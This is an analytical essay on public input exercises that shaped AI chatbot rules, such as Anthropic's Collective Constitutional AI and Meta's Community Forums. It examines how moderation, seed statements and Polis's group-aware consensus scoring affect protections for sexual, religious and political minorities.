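# Conflicts between majorities and minorities in public input exercises on AI behaviour

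## What were these exercises, and what counts as a conflict between a majority and a minority?

In a public input exercise, an organiser asks members of the public to propose, vote on or discuss rules for how an AI system should behave. Three AI companies have taken part in such exercises since 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that tries to bring the public into decisions about AI, and Meta worked with researchers at Stanford University. Most of the questions were about chatbots, programs such as Claude or ChatGPT that answer in ordinary language.

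A developer that asks the public for rules may receive one that most people like but that harms a few. Suppose most participants want a chatbot to keep quiet about homosexuality, or to treat the teaching of one religion as the truth. The developer must then either overrule the people it consulted or build the rule into a product that the affected group also uses. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises this problem about Anthropic's exercise, which it calls "a kind of rule by the majority". Huang, Liao and colleagues, who ran the exercise, chose a scoring formula partly because it helps to guard against the "tyranny of the majority" (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

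Leaving the public out has drawbacks too, because somebody still has to write the rules. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) admits that the company's employees had written the principles behind Claude and that developers therefore play an outsized role in choosing its values. Huang and colleagues defend their alternative as procedurally fair, since every participant has an equal ability to speak and vote. That is a decent argument about who should decide, but it doesn't address who bears the burden of the decision. A gay participant gets the same single vote on a rule about gay users as everyone else, though only some of the voters will ever encounter the rule.

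### How a written rule changes a model

In Anthropic's exercise, a public vote could shape a chatbot's behaviour fairly directly, because the company trains its models with a constitution, a written list of principles. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method.

1. The model receives a prompt, meaning a user's message, and produces two different responses. The prompts are typically ones that people wrote to draw out harmful answers.
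2. A grader, itself a language model, receives the prompt, both responses and a principle from the constitution. It picks the response that fits the principle better.
3. The developers gather many such choices and use them to train a scoring model, which learns to predict which responses the grader would prefer. They mix in human judgements of which responses are more helpful.
4. The chatbot then goes through further training in which responses with high scores earn a reward, so that it comes to produce more responses of that kind.

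To prepare the model for this, the developers first have it write a response, criticise the response using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrite it. They then train the model on the rewritten responses.

The grader works from very short instructions. Huang and colleagues turned the public statement "AI should be respectful" into "Choose the response that is most respectful". If a user asks how a gay couple can adopt a child, one response might explain the procedure while another politely declines to discuss it. The principle doesn't specify which response is more respectful, or to whom, so the choice depends on the grader's interpretation, and the grader makes such choices many thousands of times.

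A protective rule elsewhere in the constitution would not automatically override a restrictive one. Huang and colleagues added each principle to the list independently and left the model to trade off conflicting principles.

None of this machinery stood behind the other exercises. They produced rankings, survey results and reports, which companies could then take into account.

### The exercises

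Anthropic and CIP ran their exercise in 2023 with 1,002 adults in the United States. Participants voted on proposed rules for a chatbot on Polis, an open-source platform for large online consultations, and could add their own rules after casting at least 30 votes or voting on everything available. Anthropic then trained a research model on a constitution made from the rules that scored best.

CIP counts this among its alignment assemblies, which connect public input to a decision a partner has to make. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists five on its 2023 roadmap. In the one with OpenAI, 1,000 Americans ranked and proposed endings to a sentence about what would make AI safe for the public, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). The other three had less to do with how chatbots behave. One asked policymakers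 about AI and democracy, one asked how Creative Commons, the licensing organisation, should respond to the use of openly licensed works in AI training, and one dealt with government policy in Taiwan. The Taiwanese assembly also covered bias and discrimination, among many other subjects, and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Alignment Assemblies* describes its aim as a public consensus on the needs and risks of AI.

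In February 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) launched Global Dialogues, a recurring consultation across some 70 countries. According to CIP's *Global Dialogues*, participants are recruited through Prolific and spend 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, a platform for written group discussion. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* describes how Remesh worked in another project. Participants answered open questions and rated some of each other's answers, and software used those few ratings to estimate how far every participant would agree with every answer. CIP has made the Global Dialogues data public and, in its *Global Dialogues Challenge*, invited the public to build on it.

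The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has given two different sizes for the series. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* counts seven rounds and more than 6,000 people, while *Democracy and AI*, its review from the same year, counts six dialogues and over 10,000 participants. CIP told a reader that one round had 1,000 people. If the other rounds were about as large, the lower total is more accurate.

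Meta's exercises, called Community Forums, are deliberative polls, in which organisers survey a sample of the public, give it briefings, small-group discussions and a chance to question experts, and then survey it again. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report on the October 2023 forum on the principles that should guide chatbots. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) covers the next forum, on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta also lists an industry-wide forum on agents from November 2025, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) has since reported on a forum about AI wearables. Broxmeyer (2024), Meta's governance director, wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that publishing the results would let other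 companies, researchers and governments benefit from what participants had shared.

| Organiser | Year | Countries | Participants | Method | What participants could do | What was published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and CIP | 2023 | United States | 1,002 | Voting on Polis | Vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure"; add statements | Constitution, anonymised data and code, from Huang and colleagues |
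| CIP, with OpenAI | 2023 | United States | 1,000 | Ranking on AllOurIdeas, a survey tool | Choose between two statements at a time; add statements | Report with links to the seed statements, from the Collective Intelligence Project |
| CIP (Global Dialogues) | From 2025 | About 70 | Over 6,000 or over 10,000 in 2025; CIP's counts differ | Written discussion on Remesh | Answer questions; evaluate other people's answers | Open dataset and yearly index, from the Collective Intelligence Project |
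| Meta and Stanford | 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545, plus 1,108 who only took the surveys | Deliberative poll | Discuss and rate 38 proposals; question experts | Results by country, from Chang and colleagues |
| Meta and Stanford | 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | Deliberative poll | Discuss and rate proposals; question experts | Results report, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab |
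| Industry-wide forum, listed by Meta | 2025 | India, United States | 503 | Deliberative poll | Discuss and rate proposals; question experts | Stanford releases each forum's final report, according to Meta |

### Opinion minorities and social minorities

The word "minority" has two meanings here, which are often confused. An opinion minority consists of the people who take the less common side on a statement, whoever they are. A social minority is a group that is smaller or less powerful than the rest of its society and whose members share a trait such as sexuality, religion or political allegiance.

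The opinion minority in a vote can be very different from the social minority that the vote concerns. In an invented example, 1,000 participants, 60 of them gay, lesbian or bisexual, vote on a rule that a chatbot should not discuss same-sex relationships with teenagers. 700 agree and 300 disagree. The 300 are the opinion minority, but only 50 of them are gay, lesbian or bisexual, and the other 250 are heterosexual. The remaining ten gay, lesbian or bisexual participants voted with the majority. If those ten had also disagreed, the group would have been unanimous, but overall agreement would have fallen only from 70% to 69%.

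Polis adds another unit, the opinion group, which is a set of participants whom software groups together because they voted alike. An opinion group can be large and can consist almost entirely of people with no personal stake in a given rule. The 60 people in the example might all be in one opinion group or be spread over several. A method that protects opinion groups therefore may or may not protect social minorities, and each case has to be checked.

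Whether someone belongs to a social minority also depends on where they live. Muslims are a minority in Germany and the great majority in Turkey, and Meta held forums in both countries. Global Dialogues combines people from some 70 countries in one sample, so a participant can agree with the majority of the sample and still belong to a persecuted group at home. Political allegiance fits the definition least well, because liberals and conservatives in the United States are both large groups, and an election can change which is less powerful.

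### Three kinds of conflict

The clearest conflict occurs when a majority backs a restricting statement, which is a proposed rule that would limit what an AI system says about, or does for, a social minority. The rule about teenagers above is an example. The conflict is visible in the statement's wording and the vote count. Supporters may well describe the rule differently, for instance as a way to protect children. A statement counts as restricting because of what it would do to the minority, regardless of why people voted for it.

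A protective statement, by contrast, is a proposed rule that would protect a social minority's treatment or access to information, and the conflict arises when it fails to win enough support. For example, the organisers of Anthropic's exercise gave participants the sample statement "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities". A person could vote against that out of hostility, or because they want the same treatment for everyone. On Polis a person could also press "pass / unsure", which does not count as agreement. A failed protective statement is therefore weaker evidence of a clash than a popular restricting one. Whatever the voters' reasons, the consequence for the minority may be the same, since the rule does not reach the model.

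A general content preference, such as a wish that chatbots avoid offence, can fall harder on one group than on others even if its wording mentions no minority. Participants in Meta's 2023 forum, for example, considered whether chatbots should be allowed to discuss topics that some people might find offensive. A ban on such topics would affect most users little. It would do a gay teenager considerable harm, but only if the people or systems applying the ban regard homosexuality as offensive. A vote for such a preference therefore does not establish a conflict by itself. One would also need to know how the rule works in practice, and that cannot be learned from an opinion survey.

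A statement can fit more than one of these descriptions, because whether it is restricting or protective depends on the group being considered. A rule against criticising any religion, for example, would protect a small faith but restrict former members who want to read the arguments against it.

None of the definitions depends on how members of the minority voted. In the invented vote, ten of them supported the restriction, which would apply to them however they voted. Finding out what minorities themselves wanted requires a breakdown, meaning results reported separately for parts of the sample, such as religions or age groups.

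### Where organisers can affect the outcome

Organisers are involved in votes and surveys at four points: when they set the questions, moderate, count the responses, and when they or a developer use the results.

Whoever sets the questions decides which conflicts can appear. On Polis and AllOurIdeas, a restricting or protective statement could come from participants, who can add their own, or from the organisers, who write seed statements to show the first participants as examples. In the assembly with OpenAI, CIP had written 92 of the 136 statements that remained after moderation. Meta's participants rated a fixed set of proposals in 2023, so they could have voted on a rule about a religious minority only if the organisers had included one. Global Dialogues invites laboratories, companies, governments and civil society groups to submit questions, which gives outsiders some say over the agenda,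 though CIP works with them on the design.

Moderation is the organisers' removal or rewriting of submitted statements. In both the Anthropic and the OpenAI exercises, CIP removed hateful and offensive statements, along with duplicates and nonsense. There are good reasons for this, including participants' comfort, but the harshest restricting statements may be removed before most people can vote on them, in which case the published totals don't show how popular they would have been.

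The exercises turned individual choices into results in quite different ways. Anthropic's exercise used group-aware consensus, a score that multiplies a statement's estimated rates of agreement in each opinion group. AllOurIdeas ranks statements by how often participants choose each one over another in head-to-head comparisons. A protective statement can finish low in such a ranking even if every participant approves of it, because they found other statements more urgent. Meta's polls compare answers before and after deliberation, country by country. A low score therefore means something different in each exercise, and a ranking of priorities cannot be read as a vote on what is acceptable.

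Whether the results affect a minority depends on how the organisation uses them. Anthropic trained a research model on its public constitution. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would take part in a roundtable and consider and respond to CIP's report. Meta promises that its findings will inform product and policy decisions, and adds that their effect can take time and be spread over several decisions. These commitments differ greatly, so a popular statement calling for a restriction would be much more serious in Anthropic's exercise than in OpenAI's or Meta's.

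## What did Anthropic's 2023 exercise record about minorities, and what was left out?

The constitution from Anthropic's exercise contains no rule aimed against a sexual, religious or political minority. Several of its 75 principles protect minorities, including one about accepting people of different religions and sexual orientations. This is a better result than critics of majority rule might expect, but it needs a large caveat because CIP removed about three quarters of the statements that participants submitted, and hateful statements were among those it set out to remove. The final list also lacks counterparts to three protective statements that the organisers had written.

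### The sample

Huang and colleagues recruited their 1,002 participants through PureSpectrum, a survey company, and aimed to match the adult population of the United States by age, gender, income and geography. They could not match by race because they depended on PureSpectrum's tools for tracking demographics. Religion, sexuality and party allegiance do not appear among the matching criteria either. The sample may still have come close to the national mix on these traits, but the recruitment did not ensure it.

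In the October 2023 announcement, Huang and colleagues say the organisers also considered finding participants through social media adverts, opinion pieces, their own contacts, and chains of referrals starting from groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning. The referral chains could have given some minorities far more than their share of the votes. In a representative sample, a group that makes up 3% of the population gets about 3% of the votes, even on a rule that concerns only that group. The later paper cites researchers who argue that people disproportionately harmed by a technology are well placed to recognise the harm, and a representative sample makes little use of that knowledge. But Anthropic could hardly have presented rules from a network of AI researchers as the public's rules.

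Participants also had to know something about AI. They were asked what they had discussed with friends and family in the past month and what news they had read in the past four months, and only those who picked generative AI both times could take part. Pilots without this filter had produced confused and off-topic submissions. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. But that figure overstates how many people would pass the filter, because many people have heard of a product without discussing it with friends or family in the past month. Nobody has reported how the filter changed any minority's share of the sample.

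Participants cast 38,252 votes and, according to both the paper and the announcement, submitted 1,127 statements. The reported average of 34 votes per person doesn't fit the total of 1,002 participants, who would have averaged 38. It would fit about 1,125 voters, which may be the original turnout, since the organisers removed invalid participants from the raw data. That number is also suspiciously close to 1,127, so someone may have confused the number of people with the number of statements. Elsewhere in the paper, the organisers write that participants "submitted 275 statements", although that is the number left after moderation. If the figures are correct, moderation removed about 850 of the 1,127 statements.

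### The organisers' own examples

Before voting opened, the organisers wrote 21 seed statements. In pilots without them, participants had struggled to see what sort of rule to propose. Seven seeds drew directly on Anthropic's existing constitution and the rest were new. To get a varied list, Huang and colleagues labelled candidate seeds by type, for example as promoting good behaviour, avoiding bad behaviour or dealing with rights. Eight of the final 21 are labelled "potentially controversial". The table paraphrases the seeds most directly relevant to minorities.

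| Seed statement | Labelled potentially controversial? | Closest principle in the final constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Do not say racist or sexist things | No | Avoid racism, sexism and discrimination by race or sexual preference |
| Act in line with universal human equality | No | The same, with "treating everyone equally well" added |
| Respect the rights to freedom, equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination | No | Almost identical |
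| Balance both sides on controversial political issues | No | Give balanced, objective information that reflects all sides |
| Respect non-Western perspectives | Yes | None |
| Prioritise the needs of marginalised communities | Yes | None |
| Address and rectify historical injustices and systemic biases | Yes | None |
| Protect free speech, even for harmful or offensive content | Yes | None close; one principle favours conversation "without filter" |

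A rule against racist speech and a rule to prioritise marginalised communities both protect minorities, but only the second got the label. Presumably the organisers expected little resistance to asking a chatbot to treat people decently, and more to asking it to put some people first.

No seed mentioned a religion or a sexual orientation, and none called for a restriction on a minority. The free-speech seed comes closest, but it could help or harm a minority. It would protect an atheist whose views offend most of the neighbours, and it would also let a chatbot repeat the neighbours' insults. The organisers understandably did not write an example of a rule against Muslims or gay people, but this meant that any such rule had to come from a participant and then get past a moderator.

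The organisers think the seeds are unlikely to have materially affected the outcome, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. This seems too confident. Nine of the 21 seeds appear in the constitution in much the same words, alone or merged with similar statements. These nine include the sources of three of the constitution's clearest protections, which cover racism and sexism, human rights, and equality. The first participants also had little else to read. Under the 30-vote rule, the first participant had to go through all 21 seeds before writing anything.

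Participants voted for these rules, but the organisers wrote some of the most protective wording in the public constitution. At least one participant submitted a similar statement, that everyone should be treated equally well, which the organisers merged with their own seed statement on equality. None of the eight seed statements labelled controversial were included in the constitution, although its principle against misinformation and conspiracy theories resembles one of them.

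### What CIP removed

CIP moderated the exercise without Anthropic, using criteria the two organisations had set in advance, based on existing Polis guidelines. Huang and colleagues report that moderators removed statements that were hateful or offensive, duplicate, nonsensical, irrelevant, or too badly phrased to understand. The announcement also lists statements that were technically infeasible or concerned what the product can do rather than values. Where they could, the moderators rewrote a statement instead of deleting it. They changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users", and a version of that rule reached the constitution.

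The paper and the announcement each give two examples of removed statements. Two of the four were requests for up-to-date information, which a list of principles can't supply. Another was a request for the AI to report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing. Huang and colleagues quote the last one in the announcement. It began "AI should be restricted from those with a criminal record" and also included a request for limits on illegal uses of the product.

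People with a criminal record are a fairly small group with little power, though not a sexual, religious or political minority. The statement about them is the only published example of a removed statement that would exclude a group of people. The organisers don't specify which criterion it failed. A moderator with no opinion about this group could have removed it as infeasible rather than hostile, because a constitution governs how a chatbot answers and cannot check who is typing.

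All four examples seem to illustrate irrelevance or infeasibility. The organisers gave no example of a statement removed as hateful, and no count of removals by reason. Most of the 850 removals may have been duplicates and gibberish, as one would expect with a thousand participants, but many may also have attacked minorities. The published account is consistent with either possibility. In its launch announcement, CIP called the exercise a success and left the details of the method, including moderation, to Anthropic's post.

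The moderators let the statement "AI should not be trained with the principles of DEI" go to a vote, which is one sign that they were not especially heavy-handed. DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion, a label for policies meant to help under-represented groups, and Americans disagree sharply about it. The moderators evidently did not count opposition to such policies as hateful in itself.

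It is harder to tell where Huang and colleagues drew the line between statements they kept and statements they deleted. For example, a hypothetical rule that chatbots should not mention homosexuality to children contains no insult, and one moderator might keep it while another deletes it. Huang and colleagues admit that they made subjective judgement calls with which reasonable people can disagree.

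### What removal does to the vote record

Once a moderator removes a statement from Polis, later participants cannot vote on it. By then it may have a few votes or none, which is too few to measure its support. A hostile statement with nine agreements out of 12 early votes might have kept its lead among the next hundred voters or lost badly.

Removal also affects the summary figures for the whole exercise. Huang and colleagues measured how divisive each statement was with a polarisation index:

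polarisation index = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

If 90% agree and 10% disagree, the index is 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. An even split gives 1. The median statement scored 0.25, and the organisers concluded from this that participants tended to agree about how chatbots should behave. They also suggested that public participation could "transcend partisan divides". But they calculated the index for the 275 statements left after CIP had removed the offensive ones, which were presumably among the most likely to divide people.

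A majority could still be in conflict with a social minority over a statement with a low index. Suppose that 92% of voters support a rule against discussing a small religion, 6% oppose it and 2% are unsure. The index would be 0.14, making the rule less divisive than the typical statement in the exercise. Yet the 6% could include every member of that religion who voted.

Removing duplicates also loses the number of people who raised an idea in their own words, which is a rough sign of how much it is on people's minds. The list of 275 statements was not meant to preserve that number. If fifty people had separately asked for a rule protecting gay users, or for a rule against them, at most one version should have remained.

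The raw data might fill some of these gaps. The announcement links to the original Polis report, and the project's GitHub repository holds the data from before and after the clean-up. *Export*, a guide from the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, describes a standard table with one row per participant, giving the person's opinion group and numbers of statements, votes and agreements. Attempts to open the raw report and the repository failed, so it is unclear whether they contain removed or divisive statements about sexuality, religion or politics, and how many votes such statements received.

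### Should hateful statements have gone to a vote?

The organisers explain some of their removals in detail, such as those of irrelevant statements, but for hateful statements they give no reason beyond the guidelines they followed. A Muslim or gay participant who logs in to help write rules for a chatbot should not have to vote on whether people like them deserve contempt. Some would leave, and the vote would then underrepresent the people these statements attack.

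Votes were also scarce. The 275 statements received 38,252 votes, or about 139 each. The same votes spread over all 1,127 submissions would have come to about 34 each, too few to compare opinion groups with any confidence. This scarcity mostly supports removing duplicates and nonsense. It supports removing hateful statements only if there were many of them, and in that case the public had good reason to be told.

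The objection to moderation is that it hides how much support hostile opinions have. Support of 4% for a hateful rule would suggest a fringe view, while 60% would be a serious warning against letting the public write a constitution by vote at all, and would matter greatly to the minorities concerned.

Both sides are partly right, but they are arguing about different uses of the results. The moderation is easy to defend as part of drafting a constitution. Anthropic had no duty to train a model on a hateful rule, however many people liked it, and the moderators used criteria chosen before they saw the submissions. But the exercise is badly compromised as a survey of how Americans want chatbots to treat minorities, and the organisers' remarks about broad consensus drift towards using it as one. Publishing a count of removals by reason would have helped, without exposing participants to the removed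 statements.

### From 275 statements to 75 principles

After the vote, the organisers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. They then merged overlapping statements and reworded the results as instructions to the grader. Three people did the merging independently and settled their disagreements by consensus.

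Merging duplicate statements affects how much an idea counts, because the training method applies principles from a list and an idea that appears three times gets more weight than one that appears once. The organisers merged partly to avoid adding weight by accident, since participants who had not seen an existing statement might submit the same idea again. In the announcement, Huang and colleagues concede that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinions better, and they are not sure they made the right choice. Merging could help or hurt a minority, because it weakens popular restrictions and popular protections equally.

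The organisers merged three statements on racism, sexism and discrimination into one principle, and three on disability into another, but turned thirteen statements on accuracy and honesty into eight principles. This difference is defensible, since the honesty statements contained more separate ideas, such as admitting to flaws and refusing to lie. Still, merging the discrimination statements made sexuality less prominent. Only one of the three, that AI should not discriminate "on race or sexual preference", concerned sexuality, and in the combined principle those words come at the end of a list that begins with racism and sexism. A grader choosing between two responses may give them less attention than it would have given a separate principle.

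The web version of Huang and colleagues' table lists the wrong source statements for the principle on accepting people of different religions and sexual orientations. The two statements it lists are about asking users for clarification, and they belong to the next row, where they also appear. A note beside the principle refers to three source statements, but the table doesn't include them. It therefore doesn't show whether one participant wrote the principle's whole list of groups or the organisers assembled it from three shorter statements. If the organisers assembled it, participants never voted on the combined version.

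### The protections that got in

This principle is to choose the response that is most understanding and accepting of all types of people, "including of different races, ages, religions, sexual orientations, and economic backgrounds". It is one of several protective rules in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, which lists the public's 75 principles alongside the company's 58. Others oppose hatred and bigotry, hate speech, and discrimination by race or sexual preference, and one favours responses that are accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities.

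The public's list is more explicit about sexuality than the company's. Anthropic's own principles oppose discrimination based on religion, political opinion, national origin and several other traits, but don't mention sexual orientation or disability. The public's list does not name political opinion as something to accept or protect, though it calls for balanced information and impartial answers. Neither list names gender identity as a ground of discrimination, so a transgender user would have to rely on the general rules about equality and respect.

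Roose (2023) reports in *A Collective Constitution for AI (artificial intelligence)* that the panel "overwhelmingly agreed" that AI should be adaptable, accessible and flexible to people with disabilities, but he gives no percentage. The statements on religion and sexual orientation must have scored fairly well, since the organisers chose from the top of the ranking, but neither the paper nor the announcement gives their totals.

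Broad agreement on such a principle can also hide a conflict, even without moderation. Suppose a conservative pastor asks a chatbot for help with a sermon against same-sex marriage. Helping may seem more accepting of his religion, while declining may seem more accepting of gay people. Two participants could vote for the principle without thinking about this case, and want opposite answers to it. Huang and colleagues note that people may agree on a principle at a high level and disagree about how to apply it. They say they could have shown participants examples of model behaviour, and suggest that participants should have had a chance to deliberate with each other.

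Some of the vaguer principles could also burden minorities. The constitution calls for responses that least promote "extreme beliefs", that are as law-abiding as possible, and that are "most acceptable". The first might well disadvantage a small religious sect or a radical political party. The second would be dangerous for gay people in a country that bans homosexuality, although American voters probably did not have such a country in mind. These are general preferences about content, so their effect depends on how the grader applies them.

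### The statements that lost

The organisers published six examples of statements that went to a vote and failed. Four failed because overall agreement was low. These were the statement against DEI and statements that AI should not give advice, should be an ordained minister and should have emotion. The other two failed because the two opinion groups did not both support them. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues present this pair as "conflicting public statements", but the organisers had written both as seed statements and labelled them controversial.

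The DEI statement is therefore the only published example of participants voting down something that might have weakened protections for minorities. This reading assumes that DEI principles make a chatbot treat minorities better, which whoever submitted it would probably dispute. Its defeat offers some reassurance to those who feared that a majority would turn against minorities, but low agreement does not necessarily mean support for DEI, because participants could also press "pass / unsure". Some may have done so because they did not recognise the abbreviation. The published version gives the full phrase in square brackets, which suggests that the organisers added it later. The organisers did not analyse which statements drew many "pass" votes.

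*Alignment as Jurisprudence* criticises the exercise for leaving minority views aside and notes that the constitution omits the values of Group B, one of the two opinion groups. The DEI statement complicates this criticism. People who agreed with the statement were an opinion minority, and their view was left out, but including it would have meant telling the model to drop principles intended to help social minorities. An organiser cannot always be fair to both kinds of minority, and here the result favoured the social minorities.

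### Three protections that are missing

The seed statements on marginalised communities, historical injustices and non-Western perspectives have no counterpart among the 75 principles. The text of the paper does not report votes on any of the three, so rejection by participants is only one of several possible explanations.

The seeds may have been unpopular, or popular with only one of the opinion groups. The organisers' label fits the second explanation, but it only records their expectation before voting began. The seeds may also have narrowly missed the cutoff. The lowest score among statements in the constitution was 0.723, and the median across all statements was 0.70, so more than half fell short. Because the score multiplies the two groups' rates of agreement, a seed with 84% support in each group would have scored 0.71 and failed. A protective rule could therefore be missing from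 the constitution even though a large majority of participants wanted it.

Another possible reason the organisers left out the seed statement on historical injustices is that they found no good way to turn it into a principle for choosing between two responses. They kept only statements they could turn into such principles, and this one asked the AI to correct injustices and biases "in its decision-making algorithms". This is a guess, because they don't list it among the statements they set aside for this reason.

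Even full vote counts would not show whether people opposed these seeds out of hostility or because they wanted equal treatment. The constitution as a whole fits the equal-treatment explanation somewhat better, since it has several principles on equal treatment and none on redress or priority. But the disability principle calls for adapting to one group's particular needs, so participants did not object to every rule that singles out a minority.

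The omission of non-Western perspectives is the most striking of the three, because four of the 58 principles in Anthropic's own constitution cover them. Three are instructions to choose responses that are unlikely to offend people from non-Western audiences, traditions or backgrounds, and the fourth covers people from less industrialised, rich or capitalistic nations. All four disappeared when the American public's list replaced the company's. Some Americans with roots outside the West may have voted on the seed statement, but people living in non-Western countries had no vote. Huang and colleagues warn that their constitution is unlikely to reflect other publics, and that consulting international communities could yield different principles.

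## Does counting agreement across opinion groups protect minorities?

Statements that survived moderation in Anthropic's exercise still had to score well on group-aware consensus, which is supposed to stop a majority from getting its way. The score does this for people who vote alike on many statements, but it does much less for a sexual or religious minority whose members are scattered among the other voters. It can also block a rule that would protect such a minority as easily as one that would harm it.

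### How Polis forms opinion groups

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software they helped to build sorts people. The software starts with a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. "Agree" counts as +1, "disagree" as −1 and a pass as 0. Most of the table is empty because people rarely vote on everything. In Anthropic's exercise, the average participant voted on fewer than 40 of the 275 statements. The software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement and drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.

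The software then turns the table into a flat map using a standard technique called principal component analysis. The map's axes are the two combinations of statements that best capture the differences between participants' votes, so people who vote alike end up close together.

A two-dimensional map of votes loses a lot of detail. In a Taiwanese consultation about Uber, the two axes captured 22% and 6.2% of the variation in votes, so the map left out more than 70%.

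Finally, an algorithm called k-means divides the people on the map into clusters, which become the opinion groups. The software tries two to five clusters and keeps the number with the highest silhouette coefficient, a measure of how similar people are to their own cluster compared with the others. The Uber consultation produced two groups, one in favour of Uber and one against. Anthropic's exercise also produced two.

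This procedure gives a social minority its own group only if its members vote differently from everyone else on much of the list. Suppose a gay participant disagrees with most people about two statements on sexuality but shares their views on honesty, privacy and helpfulness. The map will place her among them. She may never see the two statements, in which case the software assigns her the average opinion on both.

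Taxi drivers might well form their own opinion group in a consultation about taxis, but there is less reason to expect gay or Muslim participants to form one in a consultation about everything a chatbot should do. Huang and colleagues did not check whether such participants had formed one, because they chose not to analyse the votes by demographic group.

### The score and its cut-off

For each statement, Polis estimates the rate of agreement in each opinion group:

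estimated rate = (1 + number of "agree" votes) ÷ (2 + number of all votes)

If 40 of 50 voters in a group agree, the group's estimated agreement rate is (40 + 1) ÷ (50 + 2), or 79%. The added 1 and 2 keep a few early votes from producing an extreme rate, and they set the rate at one half when nobody has voted. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the rate.

Group-aware consensus is the product of these rates. With two groups, A and B, the formula is:

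group-aware consensus = rate in A × rate in B

A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72. Group size makes no difference, so a group of 50 affects the score as much as a group of 900. Small and colleagues therefore claim that the score helps to protect against the tyranny of the majority and to "respect minority dissent". The Computational Democracy Project adds in *Group Informed Consensus* that one small group united against a statement can keep its score low even if every other group supports it unanimously. That is correct, but only if the software has found the small group.

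The organisers of Anthropic's exercise set the cut-off at 0.723 to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, which was 95. They did not choose it as the level of agreement that would make a rule fair to dissenters. They wanted a list of similar length because they had not modified their training algorithms and thought a very different list might cause problems. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point for the threshold, and that they could have matched the number of principles instead. Anthropic's constitution had only 58 principles, so this would probably have made the list shorter and the cut-off higher.

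Anthropic's cut-off was demanding. The Computational Democracy Project expects the score to favour options with 70–80% support across all groups, but with two groups, 80% support in each gives a score of only 0.64, well below the cut-off.

A few votes could also decide the outcome. At about 139 votes per statement, a group with 30% of the participants would have cast about 42. Suppose that 98% of the larger group agreed with a statement. It would score 0.69 if 30 of the 42 agreed and 0.735 if 32 did, so two people would have decided whether the rule reached the model.

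### Three invented votes

The following cases are invented. Each has 1,000 participants, 700 in Group A and 300 in Group B, and uses Anthropic's cut-off of 0.723. For simplicity, everyone votes on every statement, and the calculations leave out the added 1 and 2.

| Invented case | Agreement in Group A | Agreement in Group B | Agreement overall | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dissenters concentrated in one group | 98% | 70% | 90% | 0.686 | Fails |
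| 2. Social minority of 5%, spread evenly and wholly opposed | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.81 | Passes |
| 3. Protective statement with uneven support | 90% | 60% | 81% | 0.54 | Fails |

In the first case, about 90% of participants agree with a rule that a chatbot should not explain the policies of fringe political parties. The rule fails because 90 of the 104 dissenters are in Group B. If they were spread evenly across the two groups, the score would be 0.80 and the rule would pass. The formula was designed for this situation and works well here, because it lets a group with a distinct political outlook stop a rule that the larger group wants almost unanimously.

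The second case concerns a rule that a chatbot should not describe a small religion's practices to children. Fifty participants belong to the religion, 35 in Group A and 15 in Group B, which is 5% of each group. All 50 oppose the rule, and 95% of everyone else supports it. Agreement in each group is therefore 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and multiplying the two groups' agreement gives a score of 0.81. The rule passes easily despite the members' unanimous opposition.

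Overall support is almost the same in these two cases. The results differ because of where the dissenters are on the map, which has nothing to do with how much the rule would harm them.

A minority spread evenly across the opinion groups can block the second rule only if it makes up more than about 10.5% of the participants. If everyone else supported the rule, the minority would need to make up about 15%. Muslims and Jews each make up far less than a tenth of American adults, so neither could block such a rule alone in a representative sample.

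Being concentrated in one group doesn't necessarily help a minority either. If all 50 members were in Group B, agreement there would fall to 79%, but the score would still be 0.75. They could block the rule only if Group B had fewer than about 250 people. But if the 50 formed their own opinion group, the score would drop almost to zero.

The second case assumes that the minority has very few allies. The score can't exceed the overall rate of agreement, because at least one group's rate must be at or below the average. A restriction with 70% support would therefore fall below the cut-off however the software grouped the voters. This helps against openly hostile rules, which many outsiders would presumably oppose, but the protection comes from those outsiders and the high cut-off, not from the minority's own votes. Minorities are most exposed when they are small and widely disliked, or when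 a restriction sounds harmless to people it doesn't affect.

The third case is a protective statement, for example that a chatbot should answer gay teenagers' questions about relationships as fully as it answers other teenagers' questions. Support from 90% of Group A and 60% of Group B gives it a score of 0.54. The 120 people in Group B who did not agree, all of whom may have no stake in the rule, would have been enough to block it even if everyone in Group A had agreed.

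A smaller bloc could do the same. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 participants formed a separate group hostile to gay people, and only 20% of them supported the statement. The statement would score 0.19 even if 95% of everyone else supported it. Counting agreement across groups helps a small group resist a majority, but it also lets a small hostile group veto a protection for other people.

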